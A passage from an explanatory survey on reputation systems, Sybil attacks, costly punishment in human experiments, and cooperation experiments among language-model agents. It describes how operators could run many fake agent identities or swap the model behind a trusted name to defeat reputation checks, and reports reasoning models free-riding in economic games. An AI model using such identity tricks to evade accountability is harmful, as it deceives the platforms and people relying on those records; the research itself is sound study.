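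2. Member i sets any negative totals to zero and divides the rest by their sum. The results, c_ij, are i's shares of trust. They add up to 1, so nobody gains influence by exaggerating.
3. Member i asks those it trusts about everybody else, weighting each answer by its trust in whoever gives it, then asks their acquaintances, and so on. After enough rounds all members arrive at the same scores, t.
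4. In every round a fixed fraction a of all trust goes back to a few members whom the designers trusted from the start. Member i's new score is (1 − a)(c_1i t_1 + … + c_ni t_n) + a p_i, where p_i is i's portion of that starting trust.

Suppose the designers trust Ann. Ann gives nine tenths of her trust to Ben and, after one good download, one tenth to Dirk. Ben trusts only Ann. Dirk also uses a second name, Dora, and the two names give all their trust to each other. Without the fourth step, trust that reaches Dirk would never return to Ann or Ben, so Dirk and Dora would eventually hold all of it. With that step and *a* set at 0.2, Ann ends up with 47 per cent, Ben with 34 and Dirk's two names with 19. If Dirk had not used Dora and had given his trust to Ann, he would have scored 4 per cent. The fake name therefore more than doubles the score under his own name, to over 10 per cent, even though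 the starting member is trustworthy.

In EigenTrust, a newcomer whom nobody has rated scores zero, so a defector gains nothing by returning under a new name, but honest newcomers also have to build trust from zero. Kamvar and colleagues call the system's pre-trusted members essential and warn against choosing any who belong to a colluding group. In their simulations, EigenTrust reduced bad downloads even when 70 per cent of the members colluded. Several members calculate each score and settle disagreements by majority vote, so a coalition with enough of those members could still control the result.

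Cheng and Friedman (2005), in *Sybilproof reputation mechanisms*, showed that some such starting point is unavoidable. A scoring rule is symmetric if it depends only on the pattern of ratings, not on who the members are. No symmetric rule can prevent members from gaining rank with fake names, because a defector could build a replica of the entire network out of fake members. The rule would score the replica the same way as the original, so the fake counterpart of the most respected member would score as high as the real one. Loiseau (2016), in *Network Economics*, gives a stronger version of the theorem, in which every symmetric rule fails even if members may add only one fake name.

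Asymmetric rules, which measure trust outward from a chosen member, can do better. The max-flow rule treats each rating as a limit on how much trust can pass from one member to another, and scores each member by how much could reach them from the starting point. Trust can reach a defector's fake names only through honest members' ratings of the defector, so no fake can score more than the defector could alone. Loiseau notes that defectors might still overtake others under this rule by no longer passing trust on to a rival who depends on it, but that a path-based rule called PathRank prevents this as well. In *Achieving Sybil-Proofness in Distributed Work Systems*, Stannat, Ileri and colleagues (2021) credit max-flow itself with preventing both the higher scores and the overtaking. They object that if a flow of 5 reaches the defector, ten fakes behind it can score 5 each, and all ten can ask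 for help.

In *Manipulation-Resistant Reputations Using Hitting Time*, Hopcroft and Sheldon (2008) aim to limit the damage rather than rule it out. Their score is the chance that a random walk along the ratings reaches a member before it restarts. Members can't raise their own scores by rating others, because those ratings affect the walk only after it has reached them. If every walk starts from Ann and has a 0.2 chance of restarting at each step, Dirk scores 0.19 with or without Dora. But Dora gets a score of 0.15, so Stannat and colleagues' objection applies here too. In *MeritRank*, Nasrulin, Ishmaev and Pouwelse (2022) conjecture that no reputation system can be at once generally applicable, free of trusted parties and Sybil-resistant.

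### What is different about AI agents

AI agents make it easier to keep up many false identities. Instead of playing thirty characters, an operator can start thirty copies of an agent, and each copy can hold conversations, do useful work and build up a good record before it cheats. Platforms already face simpler versions of this problem. *Infrastructure for AI Agents* (Chan, Wei and colleagues, 2025) mentions a man who defrauded Spotify of millions of dollars by generating music and streaming it from fake accounts.

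Copying also makes it unclear what a record should attach to. Chan and colleagues distinguish a model from an agent instance, which is a running copy of the model with its own user, history and tools. If records attach to instances, every new copy starts with no record, but if they attach to the model, one user's misconduct counts against all its other users.

AI agents also allow the reverse of whitewashing, in which the name stays the same but the agent behind it changes. The operator can swap the model, rewrite its instructions or give it new tools, and still keep the good record earned before the change.

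The first is identity binding, in which someone authenticates a person or company and links that identity to an agent or its actions, much as a number plate links a car to its owner. An intermediary could keep the link private and disclose it only when the law requires. Binding establishes who can be held responsible for the agent, and it makes false names about as hard to get as extra legal identities. It doesn't show which model is running or what the agent will do. It also reduces the anonymity that whistleblowers and people in support groups for illnesses such as AIDS need.

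An agent ID identifies one instance, uses cryptography to prevent forgery, and can carry further details, such as the identity bound to the agent or an auditor's certificate. Login tokens already identify agents to individual services, but an ID could also connect an agent's dealings with different services and connect a sub-agent to the agent that created it, which the tokens can't do. An ID shows that today's partner is using the same credential as last week's, but the credential may have been stolen, and the model or its instructions may have changed. An attached certificate is only as reliable as its issuer. Chan and colleagues cite TRUSTe, which certified websites' privacy policies, often without checking anything. There is evidence that websites with its certificate were less trustworthy than those without.

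Remote attestation provides evidence of which software is running. A processor holds a secret key installed by its manufacturer. When software loads, the processor computes a hash, a short fingerprint that changes if any part of the software changes. The other party sends a fresh random number, and the processor signs it together with the fingerprint. The other party then checks the signature against the manufacturer's certificate and compares the fingerprint with that of an approved version. If the fingerprint covers the model and its standing instructions, the next check will reveal a change to either, even if the agent keeps the same name.

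A matching fingerprint shows that genuine hardware loaded that exact software. It doesn't show how the software will behave, which would take a proof about the code or a test of the model, and it doesn't cover anything outside the fingerprint, such as messages the agent reads later. Because a thousand copies of an agent share one fingerprint, attestation alone doesn't show how many parties control them. Attestation also makes the manufacturer a trusted authority of the kind Douceur described.

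### Standards in 2026

Official work on agent identity is at an early stage. *Accelerating the Adoption of Software and AI Agent Identity and Authorization* (Booth, Fisher and colleagues, 2026), a February draft from the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), sets out ideas for a possible demonstration project. NIST (2026) invited comments until 2 April on how to identify and authorise agents, audit their actions, and prevent anyone from later denying those actions. The plan is to adapt existing standards, including the login protocols OAuth and OpenID Connect, according to Biometric Update's *NIST concept paper explores identity and authorization controls for AI agents*. Logs would trace each action to an agent's ID and, through identity binding, to the human who delegated the authority.

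Identiverse's *Advancing Standards for Agent Identity* reports that the draft drew more than 600 formal responses. The demonstration project was still being planned. On the project page, *Software and SI Agent Identity and Authorization*, NIST describes it as a potential project and asks for views on its scope, feasibility and value. Meanwhile, agents use credentials designed for people and ordinary software. Chan and colleagues found in 2025 that dealings between agents had no authentication system comparable to the logins and customer checks that online services and banks use.

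*Risks and controls for multi-agent systems* (Reid, O'Callaghan and colleagues, 10 August 2026), a report for the Australian government, lists agent identity standards among the gaps in the infrastructure that other safeguards depend on. A company can issue identities to its own agents, and companies that share a platform can agree on who issues them. On the open internet, the report's third setting, agents meet with no central governing authority. Douceur found that Sybil attacks are practically impossible to prevent under those conditions.

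## When does punishment work, and who pays for it?

Once members can't abandon their identities, a group can punish defectors. But whoever does the punishing usually loses time or money, or gets into a quarrel. Economists have measured how much of this burden people will accept. Most later work starts from an experiment that Ernst Fehr and Simon Gächter published in 2002 as *Altruistic punishment in humans*.

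### A game with fines

Fehr and Gächter had people play a public goods game in groups of four. Each player received 20 money units and decided how many to put into a common pot. The experimenters multiplied the pot by 1.6 and shared it equally, so a contributor got back 0.4 of every unit they put in. *Towards a Biopsychological Understanding of Costly Punishment* uses the same game and gives the payoffs. If everyone contributes everything, each player ends up with 32 units. If one player contributes nothing and the other three contribute everything, the free rider ends up with 44 and the others with 24 each.

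The experiment had six rounds without punishment and six with it. In the rounds with punishment, players saw what the others had given and could then pay to fine them. Each unit spent took three from the target, and the money went back to the experimenters. The groups changed after every round. Since no two players met more than once, as Elster (2005) notes, nobody could use punishment to build a reputation.

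Sigmund's *Punish or perish?* reports that players who couldn't fine each other began by giving slightly more than half of their money, then gave less and less. Players who could began at close to 60 per cent, and their contributions rose quickly. In an earlier experiment by Fehr and Gächter, 82.5 per cent of the players in groups that stayed together gave everything in the last round with fines.

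A player who keeps all 20 units gives up a return of 8, so free riding gains 12. The other three players can cancel that gain by spending 4 units between them on punishment, and a larger fine makes free riding unprofitable. A player who withholds less gains 0.6 for each unit withheld, which the others can cancel by spending 0.2. Hetzer and Sornette (2013), in *The Co-Evolution of Fairness Preferences and Costly Punishment*, pooled the data from three such experiments and found that the amount people spent on fining someone rose roughly in proportion to how far that person's contribution fell below their own.

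A fine of 12 deters a player who compares free riding with contributing. It may not deter a player who copies the richest member of the group, because the free rider still has 32 after the fine and the contributors have at most 24. The fine must exceed 20 to leave the free rider with less than 24, and imposing it takes 7 units of spending.

Punishment also makes the group poorer at first. A lone free rider costs the group 12 units, because the 20 units he keeps would have grown to 32 if he had contributed them. The fine destroys another 16 units, 12 from the free rider and 4 from the punishers. If the free rider contributes fully from then on, the group gains 12 units a round and more than recovers the 16 by the second round after the fine.

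### The second-order free rider

Suppose Ann, Ben and Clara contribute everything and Dirk contributes nothing. Ann spends 4 on fining him. Dirk ends the round with 32, Ben and Clara with 24 each, and Ann with 20, which is what she started with. If the group stays together and Dirk reforms, Ann gets 8 more in every later round and soon recovers her 4. If the groups change, as they did in 2002, strangers benefit from Dirk's reform instead. In both cases Ben and Clara do better than Ann by leaving the fine to her. They are second-order free riders, who contribute to the pot but not to punishing defectors.

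Sigmund explains how this can end a group's cooperation. When everybody contributes, there is nobody to fine, so punishers and non-punishers earn the same, and non-punishers can spread by chance. Whenever a few defectors appear, punishers give up some of their earnings to fine them, so non-punishers earn more and spread faster. Eventually too few punishers remain to stop the defectors, who replace both kinds of contributor. Punishment is also hard to start. A few punishers among defectors would have to fine nearly everyone they met, losing much of their own earnings while having little effect on each defector.

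Punishing the non-punishers as well is one remedy, but members who fine defectors and spare non-punishers then save money, so they would have to be punished too, and so on without end. Also, nobody can spot a non-punisher until somebody defects. When Sigmund reviewed the experiments in 2007, they had not shown that people punish others for not punishing.

Another answer relies on punishment costing little once free riders are rare. If a group meets one full free rider every hundred rounds, fining each one 12 costs an average of 0.04 a round. Ben and Clara gain very little by not punishing, whereas a free rider still gains 12 every time it goes unpunished. Even a weak force in favour of punishers could make up for 0.04. Robert Boyd, Herbert Gintis and colleagues proposed competition between groups as that force in *The evolution of altruistic punishment* (2003). Sigmund describes another model,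 in which people tend to copy whatever is common as well as whatever succeeds. Copying what is common protects punishers once they are in the majority, but it also keeps them from becoming established among defectors.

Emotion could also be such a force. Fehr and Gächter concluded that people punished because free riders made them angry. Hetzer and Sornette simulated how such a motive might evolve, using agents that could inherit different attitudes to fairness. The agents came to dislike earning less than others relative to what they had put in, and they then spent about as much on punishment as people do in the laboratory. Agents in the simulation could fine only those who gave less than they did, and Hetzer and Sornette limit the comparison to participants from Western cultures.

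*Coordinated punishment of defectors sustains cooperation and can proliferate when rare* (Boyd, Gintis and Samuel Bowles, 2010) models punishers who first signal that they are willing to act, then punish defectors only if enough others signal too. A few punishers in a group of defectors therefore lose no more than it takes to signal. When there are enough punishers, they share the burden of punishing each free rider, and the total burden shrinks as more join in. In Fehr and Gächter's game, where the total cost stays the same, sharing alone would reduce Ann's payment from 4 to 1.33. Many people seem to prefer punishing with others. In experiments by Lucas Molleman, Gächter and colleagues (2019), the most common preference was to punish someone only if another person did too.

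### A fund paid in advance

Members can also pay for punishment before anyone defects, much as taxpayers pay for a police force. *Social learning promotes institutions for governing the commons* (Sigmund, De Silva and colleagues, 2011) compared this arrangement, called pool punishment, with peer punishment, in which members impose fines themselves after the game. A fund has the advantage of exposing second-order free riders immediately, because anyone can see who hasn't paid in.

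In their model, five people drawn from a population of 100 get the chance to play a public goods game. A contribution costs 1, and the other players share a return of 3. Someone who would rather not take part earns 1 elsewhere. Paying into the fund costs 0.7, and each payer in the group adds 0.7 to every defector's fine. Peer punishers instead pay 0.7 for each defector they fine, and the defector loses 0.7 to each of them. Players mostly copy those who earn more, and very occasionally switch at random. The model's formulas for the long run give these shares of the population:

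| Punishers available | Second-order free riders go unpunished | Second-order free riders pay fines too |
|---|---|---|
| **Peer only** | Peer punishers 94% | Peer punishers 94% |
| **Pool only** | Pool punishers 14% | Pool punishers nearly 100% |
| **Both** | Peer punishers 95% | Pool punishers nearly 100% |

The fund prevails only if it fines those who don't pay into it. A contributor who skips the payment saves 0.7 but is fined 2.8 if the other four members pay. Peer punishers face no such fine if they stop punishing, and in the simulations second-order free riders, who contribute but don't punish, sometimes displaced them. Defectors then moved in, and cooperation had to start again. But everyone earns less with the fund. When all five members pay into it, each earns 1.3 a round, compared with 2 each for five peer punishers with nobody to punish.

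Both kinds of punishment got started only if players could stay out of the game. When taking part was compulsory, defectors took over for good. When it was voluntary, players left once most of the others were defecting, since the payoff of 1 for staying out was better than nothing. A few contributors could then do well by playing with each other, which attracted defectors again. Each turn of this cycle gave punishers another chance to establish themselves.

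Arne Traulsen, Torsten Röhl and Manfred Milinski offered people the same choice in *An economic experiment reveals that humans prefer pool punishment to maintain the commons* (2012). Most participants chose to pay into a fund if it also punished those who didn't pay. Sigmund and colleagues leave open how members would set up such a fund and who would stop its officers from abusing it.

### When punishment makes things worse

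More cooperation doesn't by itself make people better off. In *Winners don't punish*, Anna Dreber, David Rand, Drew Fudenberg and Martin Nowak (2008) had pairs play a repeated Prisoner's Dilemma in which a player could also pay 1 to take 4 from the other. People cooperated more when they had this option, but they didn't earn more on average. The highest earners tended not to use it. When their partner defected, they defected in return.

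That is a good reason not to give up payoff to punish a partner in a two-player game. It is a weaker reason in a public goods game, where a player can't single out the defector by withholding a contribution.

A more serious problem is that people also fine those who contribute. In *Antisocial punishment across societies* (2008), Benedikt Herrmann, Christian Thöni and Gächter ran the four-player game in 16 cities, with groups that stayed together for ten rounds. Players in some cities fined almost only low contributors, while players in others fined high contributors about as heavily as low ones. In several cities, this cancelled the benefit of having punishment. With fines available, players contributed an average of 18 of their 20 units in Boston and fewer than 6 in Athens. Antisocial punishment was more common in countries with a weak rule of law and weak norms of civic cooperation.

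Some punishment is revenge. In *I Dare You to Punish Me*, players could respond to punishment with more punishment. In the first punishment round, contributors spent the most on fining non-contributors. After that, spending no longer depended on who had contributed, and players responded to provocation instead. Punishment can also enforce bad rules. *Peer punishment promotes enforcement of bad social norms* reports that punishment helped to enforce contributions even in a game where contributing did the group no good.

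The losses in the early experiments came partly from stopping them too soon. Most ended after six or ten rounds, when players had paid for the punishment but had little time to benefit from it. Gächter, Elke Renner and Martin Sefton compared games of 10 and 50 rounds in *The Long-Run Benefits of Punishment* (2008). In the long games, groups that could punish earned more than groups that couldn't, because players seldom needed to fine anyone once everyone expected defectors to be punished. Punishment can therefore bring in more than it costs, at least in stable groups that punish defectors. This doesn't apply to groups whose members fine each other for contributing, and Sigmund and colleagues left such antisocial punishment out of their model.

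### Refusal and exclusion

Members can also punish a defector by refusing to help it. In the donation game with b = 3 and c = 1, the defector then loses 3 and the member who refuses saves 1. At Fehr and Gächter's prices, a fine of 3 costs the punisher 1. Refusal therefore hurts the defector just as much and leaves the member 2 better off than fining would, so nobody gains by leaving the punishment to others, provided that onlookers don't mistake refusal for defection.

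Fines and withholding help can also work together. In an experiment by Bettina Rockenbach and Milinski, which Sigmund describes, some groups that could impose fines alternated a public goods game with rounds in which players could help one another individually. Players withheld help from those who had contributed little to the pot. These groups spent less on fines than groups that had only fines, aimed their fines more accurately at free riders, and contributed more.

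Exclusion cuts a defector off from all further benefits. In Fehr and Gächter's game, a member of a fully cooperating group earns 32 a round, while someone playing alone would keep 20. An expelled member therefore loses 12 in each remaining round. Free riding once gains 12, so the threat of expulsion deters anyone who expects to stay for more than one further round. Expulsion also benefits the remaining members if the pot still grows by the same factor, because three contributors earn 32 each without a free rider and 24 each with one.

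In *Cooperation under the Threat of Expulsion in a Public Goods Experiment* (2005), Matthias Cinyabuguma, Talbot Page and Louis Putterman let groups vote to expel members. Contributions rose to nearly 100 per cent of what players had, and the groups earned considerably more than those without the vote. But exclusion works only where a group can withhold the benefit, and neighbours can't withhold a dyke's protection from one household that refuses to help maintain it. Expulsion is also harsh on members who defected by accident or whom the others misjudged, and the group loses whatever an expelled member would have contributed after a milder penalty.

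### Monitoring and graduated sanctions

Communities that share a resource have often preferred milder penalties. In *Governing the Commons* (1990), the political scientist Elinor Ostrom compared groups that had managed pastures, forests, irrigation channels and fisheries, some for centuries, with others that had failed. She identified eight principles that the lasting groups shared, including clear limits on who may use the resource, a say for users in changing the rules, and cheap ways to settle disputes. Two others concern enforcement. The people who watch over the resource are users or answer to the users, and penalties start small and rise according to the seriousness and context of the offence.

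Watching others is also a public good, and many of the communities made it easy or rewarded it. Where farmers take turns with irrigation water, the farmer whose turn is ending would like to keep the gate open longer, but the next farmer is already waiting beside it. In the Swiss village of Törbel, no household could send more cows to the summer pasture than it could feed over the winter, and the official who fined offenders kept half of the fines.

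Ostrom also argued for starting with a small penalty because most people will follow a rule if they believe that others do, and a token fine shows that somebody is watching. A small penalty also allows for mistakes and emergencies. A heavy fine on a farmer who took extra water to save a dying crop would mainly breed resentment, which could lead to retaliation like the vendettas in the laboratory experiments. Repeat offenders face larger penalties and finally expulsion. Ostrom's comparison can't isolate what each principle contributes, because the successful communities tended to have most of them.

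*Covenants with and without a Sword* (1992), by Ostrom, James Walker and Roy Gardner, reports laboratory experiments on people sharing a resource. Groups that could talk and then chose their own system of fines got close to the highest possible yield, even after the fines were subtracted. Groups that had fines imposed on them without a chance to talk did much worse.

### Punishment among learning programs

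Törbel's official earned money by punishing. In *Investigating the impact of direct punishment on the emergence of cooperation*, Dasgupta and Musolesi (2025) varied the reward for punishing in simulations of agents that learn by reinforcement, adjusting their choices by trial and error to collect more reward. Each population had five agents, and each agent had up to three small neural networks: one for choosing partners, one for playing the Prisoner's Dilemma and one for deciding whether to punish. The agents played 2,000 episodes of ten rounds, and Dasgupta and Musolesi repeated every experiment twenty times.

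After each round, the two partners could punish each other (direct punishment), or agents who weren't involved could punish them (third-party punishment). Dasgupta and Musolesi tested each kind alone and both together, with and without partner selection, for six combinations in total. Each agent's reputation was visible to everyone. It rose by 1 for cooperating and by 2 for punishing a defector, and fell by 1 for defecting and by 3 for punishing a cooperator.

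Punishing took 10 from the punisher and 3 from the target, but anyone who punished a defector received a reward from the environment. When that reward was 7, an agent lost 3 overall by punishing a defector. Agents stopped punishing, and cooperation collapsed in all six combinations, even though a good reputation could have brought punishers more partners. When the reward was 12, punishers gained 2, and agents learned to cooperate in all six combinations.

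So the second-order problem disappeared only when somebody else paid the punishers. In Törbel the reward came out of the fine, but in the simulation a defector lost just 3, which couldn't have covered the reward of 12. The environment paid the reward and determined which punishments were deserved. Whoever runs a platform for AI agents could also pay such a reward, but would need the money and a reliable way to tell which punishments were deserved.

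With the higher reward, populations with both kinds of punishment cooperated the soonest and the most of the six combinations, but earned the least in total. They had twice as many opportunities to punish and kept using some of them on cooperators, at a loss of 13 each time. Third-party punishment alone also produced a lot of cooperation, but agents still punished some cooperators. Dasgupta and Musolesi suggest that defectors became rare before the agents had learned whom to punish.

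Direct punishment took the opposite course. For about 350 episodes most agents defected, and early on they often punished cooperators. Because there were so many defectors, agents then learned to punish only them, and cooperation rose steeply. Once few defectors were left to profit from, punishment became rare, and about a tenth of the agents kept defecting. These populations still earned the most, especially with partner selection, which also reduced the swings between free riding and punishment. Populations of up to 30 agents behaved similarly.

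Reputation helped when agents chose partners but did harm when they decided whether to punish. Agents in every population with partner selection learned to choose cooperative partners nearly all the time. When agents had reputation and memory of past moves but no partner selection or punishment, everyone defected. Defection also spread when agents could see a target's reputation while deciding whether to punish, under both direct and third-party punishment. Agents cooperated more if they judged only what the target had just done.

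## Do reputation and punishment work among language-model agents?

Dasgupta and Musolesi's agents knew nothing at the start and learned only from rewards. Language models are programs trained on large amounts of text, including a great deal of human writing about fairness, revenge and game theory, and agents built on them can read the rules of a game in plain English. Researchers have tested such agents in the classic games to see whether the defences that protect groups of people also protect groups of models.

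### Differences among the models of 2024

In *Cultural Evolution of Cooperation among LLM Agents*, Vallinder and Hughes (2025) had groups of 12 agents, all running on the same model, play a donation game. Each agent started with 10 units. In every round, donors chose how much to give up, and recipients got twice that amount. Donors could see how much their recipient had given on its last turn as donor, how much that earlier recipient had given before that, and so on for up to three steps. After 12 rounds, the richer half survived, and six new agents read the survivors' strategies before writing their own. The cycle ran for ten generations.

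In the most successful runs, Claude 3.5 Sonnet agents reached thousands of units each, Gemini 1.5 Flash agents hundreds, and GPT-4o agents a few tens at most. Claude agents gave more from the start, and the more generous ones were more likely to survive, so giving increased over the generations. Giving declined in every run with GPT-4o agents.

Vallinder and Hughes also tried a version in which agents could pay to punish each other. According to the longer version of the paper, *Cultural Evolution of Cooperation among LLM Agents* (2024), this option somewhat raised the average wealth of Claude agents, substantially lowered that of Gemini agents and made little difference to GPT-4o agents. Herrmann, Thöni and Gächter had similarly found that fines helped groups of people in some cities but not in others.

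### Reasoning models and free riding

Two studies from 2025 found that reasoning models, which work through a problem in many written steps before they answer, often cooperated less than ordinary models.

Guzman Piedrahita, Yang and colleagues (2025), in *Corrupted by Reasoning*, had seven agents play 15 rounds of a public goods game. In every round, each agent received 20 tokens and chose between a group with sanctions and a group without. Members of the group with sanctions got another 20 tokens, which they could keep or spend on rewarding and punishing each other. Each token spent on a reward gave the target 1 token, and each token spent on punishment took away 3. Agents based on Llama 3.3 70B, which is not a reasoning model, contributed an average of 18.7 of their 20 tokens, about as much as people had in an earlier experiment with the same design. Agents based on OpenAI's reasoning model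 o1-mini contributed an average of 5.4, and in 69 per cent of cases they gave no more than a quarter of their tokens. Another reasoning model, o3-mini, consistently gave about 10 tokens per round at its low and medium settings and rarely free-rode.

All the models rewarded more often than they punished, whereas people had punished five times for every three rewards. Groups of ordinary models had no free riders, so they had little to punish. But o1-mini groups had many free riders and still rewarded more often than they punished.

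Li and Shirado (2025), in *Spontaneous Giving and Calculated Greed in Language Models*, compared ordinary models with reasoning models from the same developers. GPT-4o contributed in 96 of 100 one-off public goods games, while the reasoning model o1 contributed in 20. Reasoning lowered Gemini 2.0 Flash's contributions from 100 to 2. Claude 3.7 Sonnet's fell only slightly, from 99 without extended thinking to 93 with it. Reasoning affected punishment less consistently. When the models were bystanders who could pay to punish a defector, GPT-4o did so in 98 of 100 trials and o1 in 59, but DeepSeek's reasoning model punished in all 100, compared with 95 for its ordinary model.

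Li and Shirado then put four agents together for ten rounds. Groups of GPT-4o agents earned an average of 3,932 points, while groups of o1 agents averaged 740. In mixed groups, o1 earned more than GPT-4o by free-riding on its contributions, and GPT-4o gradually contributed less, which is how defection spreads in the basic theory.

Agents in these games did best for themselves by free riding. In Li and Shirado's one-off game, a contributor got back half of what it put in. Guzman Piedrahita and colleagues relabelled every agent after each round, so no agent could build a reputation, good or bad. The results could therefore mean that reasoning makes models more selfish, or only that it makes them better at working out what a selfish player should do. If the second explanation is right, reasoning models should cooperate when cooperating earns them more than free riding.

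### Four ways to make cooperation pay

*CoopEval* (Tewolde, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) compared four mechanisms that are meant to make cooperation in an agent's own interest. It tested Claude Sonnet 4.5, GPT-5.2, Gemini 3 Flash with and without reasoning, Qwen3-30B and the older GPT-4o, and told every agent to maximise its own points. The agents played a Prisoner's Dilemma, a three-player public goods game, a trust game and a traveller's dilemma. In the trust game, one player decides whether to invest with another, who decides whether to share the returns. In the traveller's dilemma, two sellers each name a price from 2 to 5. If they name the same price, both earn it. Otherwise the cheaper seller earns the lower price plus 2, and the other earns the lower price minus 2. Both would earn 5 by naming 5, but each can gain by undercutting the other, until both name 2.

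When the agents played these games once, with no mechanism, the newer models nearly always defected, whether or not they were reasoning models. GPT-4o still cooperated about half the time, though only about a fifth of the time in the public goods game. Tewolde and colleagues speculate that developers now train all their models on written-out reasoning. The agents were also told to maximise their points, which in a one-off dilemma means defecting, so the result may be a poor guide to how the same models behave without that instruction.

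The four mechanisms worked as follows:

- **Repetition:** The same agents kept playing each other, with an 80 per cent chance of another round each time, and saw what everyone had done in the last three rounds.
- **Reputation:** Agents met new partners every round. In one version they saw a partner's recent rounds. In a longer version they also saw how that partner's earlier partners had behaved, and those agents' partners before them.
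- **Mediation:** Agents could let a mediator choose for them. Its published plan depended on how many agents had delegated their choice to it.
- **Contracts:** Agents could agree in advance on payments to each other that depended on what each of them did. A contract took effect only if everybody signed.

For mediation and contracts, each agent proposed a design, and the agents then voted on which one to use.

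Tewolde and colleagues proved that all four mechanisms can support cooperation. If a game has an outcome that every player prefers to one of its Nash equilibria, rational players can reach the payoffs of that outcome in a subgame perfect equilibrium under each mechanism. In such an equilibrium, nobody would gain by departing from their plan at any point, even after someone else has defected. Repetition and reputation also need a high enough chance of another round. The proof for reputation uses Sugden's idea of standing and requires the longer records, with no limit on how far back they go. With only three rounds of history, as in the experiment, the proof yields an ordinary Nash equilibrium, which may rest on threats that nobody would want to carry out. Universal defection remains an equilibrium under all four mechanisms, so the theorem doesn't predict which outcome actual agents will reach.

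The experiment showed large differences. In this table 0 is the payoff when everyone defects and 1 the payoff when everyone cooperates, averaged over the four games:

| | Six models in equal shares | After simulated selection |
|---|---|---|
| **No mechanism** | 0.07 | 0.02 |
| **Repetition** | 0.59 | 0.99 |
| **Reputation, partner's record** | 0.32 | not calculated |
| **Reputation, longer records** | 0.23 | not calculated |
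| **Mediation** | 0.70 | 1.00 |
| **Contracts** | 0.80 | 1.00 |

Reputation's average scores were low, but its scores varied widely between games. On the same scale, the version with only the partner's record scored 0.67 in the trust game, 0.41 in the Prisoner's Dilemma, 0.17 in the public goods game and 0.04 in the traveller's dilemma.

### Why mediation and contracts led

Take the two-sided donation game with b = 3 and c = 1, and a mediator that helps if both agents delegate and refuses if only one does. An agent's payoffs are then:

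| | The other delegates | The other helps | The other refuses |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Delegate** | 2 | 3 | 0 |
| **Help** | −1 | 2 | −1 |
| **Refuse** | 0 | 3 | 0 |

An agent does at least as well by delegating as by any alternative, whatever the other agent does. A defector gets nothing from an agent that delegates, so delegating lets an agent offer to cooperate without risking exploitation.

With a contract, the agents still make their own choices, but the payoffs change. If both have agreed that anyone who refuses to help must pay the other 2, the payoffs are:

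| | The other helps | The other refuses |
|---|---|---|
| **Help** | 2 | 1 |
| **Refuse** | 1 | 0 |

Helping now earns 1 more than refusing in both columns. Any payment above 1 would make helping earn more than refusing, because an agent saves 1 by refusing.

Neither table requires an agent to judge another agent's character. In *A Science of Cooperation Infrastructure*, Tewolde suggests that this is why the two mechanisms did best, since contracts spell out the new incentives and mediation reduces the final decision to whether to delegate. It also helped that a group needed only one good design. In most of the games, at least one proposal won unanimous approval 70 to 90 per cent of the time, and agents nearly always signed the winning contract. Mediation did worse than contracts mainly because GPT-4o and Qwen3-30B often failed to delegate.

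A group's average payoff can be high even when one member is treated badly. In the public goods game with contracts, Claude Sonnet 4.5 earned an average of 0.85 points, less than the 1 point it would have earned if everyone had defected. Qwen3-30B earned 1.78, more than the 1.5 that each player gets under full cooperation. These averages come from few games and vary a lot, but Tewolde and colleagues also describe Claude as sometimes overly nice under contracts.

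A contract also works only if someone can collect the payments, and a mediator has to follow its published plan. The experimenters' software always did both. Agents on the open internet would need an authority they all trust, which they also lack for checking identities.

### Why longer records did worse

The language-model agents cooperated less when they had longer records, and in the Prisoner's Dilemma they cooperated most when the records covered only two rounds. Longer records should in theory work better, because they help observers tell a justified refusal from plain defection.

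The agents could see other players' records but had no shared rule for judging them. When GPT-5.2 classified the agents' written reasoning, 58 per cent of decisions under reputation showed uncertainty about other players' intentions or strategies, far more than under the other mechanisms. In 80 to 100 per cent of cases, agents defected against partners who had just defected. They were also less cooperative towards partners who had just cooperated than towards partners with no history, so a good record did little to encourage cooperation. Apart from the two Gemini versions, the models defected in at least half of the opening rounds of the public goods game and the traveller's dilemma, before there was any record to judge.

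Wei and colleagues found a related weakness when they asked GPT-5 and Gemini 2.5 Pro to judge players in a three-player game. Under a basic prompt, both models approved of nearly all cooperation and disapproved of nearly all defection, regardless of who the co-players were. This is close to image scoring, in which information about earlier partners makes no difference.

Longer records sometimes help cooperation. When Vallinder and Hughes cut the donors' information from three steps to one, cooperation increased less among Claude agents and no longer emerged among Gemini agents. The agents in each group came from a single model and could read the strategies of earlier survivors, which may have given them the common rule that CoopEval's mixed groups lacked.

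### Selection among the models

Tewolde and colleagues also simulated what would happen if users switched to whichever models earned the most. They ran replicator dynamics for 1,000 steps, starting with equal shares of the six models. Without a mechanism, GPT-4o died out because the others exploited it, and average payoffs fell. With repetition, mediation or contracts, payoffs rose almost to the level of full cooperation.

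The mediation table shows how this can happen. Agents that delegate help each other and give nothing to agents that defect, so assortment is as high as it can be. A model that doesn't learn to delegate earns less and becomes rarer. Tewolde and colleagues couldn't run the calculation for reputation, because an agent's payoff there depends on the whole mix of agents it meets rather than on each pairing separately.

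The simulation changed only how common each of the six existing models was. It didn't retrain any of them or add a new one designed to exploit the mechanisms. These mechanisms favoured the better cooperators among the six, which is a weaker result than showing that the mechanisms can resist any possible invader.

### Gossip as a source of verdicts

Zhu, Lin and colleagues (2026), in *Talk, Judge, Cooperate*, had agents pass on judgements as well as facts. In their framework, ALIGN, agents play a donation game in which a donor who helps loses 1 and the recipient gains 5, and no two agents meet twice. Only the recipient sees what the donor did, and it then writes a message to the whole group in one of five tones: praise, neutral report, mockery, complaint or criticism. Before acting, each agent reads the messages and writes a short reflection on how to serve its own long-term interest.

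Without gossip, six of the eight models never helped. With gossip, agents helped in 60 to 100 per cent of cases, depending on the model. DeepSeek-V3.1 in its reasoning mode went from never helping to always helping. Defection is the only equilibrium when agents know that the game will end after a fixed number of rounds. In that setting, reasoning models mostly defected even with gossip, while some ordinary chat models kept helping. The DeepSeek reasoning agents also helped less when future payoffs counted for less.

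This suggests that the reasoning models of 2025 free-rode because it was in their interest. But reasoning doesn't reliably lead agents to follow incentives. With gossip, Kimi-K2 and Qwen3-235B, which Zhu and colleagues class as reasoning models, helped only about 70 per cent of the time, less often than three of the four chat models did. In CoopEval's Prisoner's Dilemma with reputation, agents cooperated most when the chance of another round was the lowest that Tewolde and colleagues tested, whereas theory predicts the opposite.

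Zhu and colleagues then added a greedy agent that never helped and never gossiped. Agents based on the eight models helped it in between 0 and 31 per cent of encounters. For every model, the gap between how often agents helped ordinary members and how often they helped the greedy agent was at least 0.54. With b = 5 and c = 1, the assortment condition requires a gap of only 0.2, so the greedy agent was clearly worse off.

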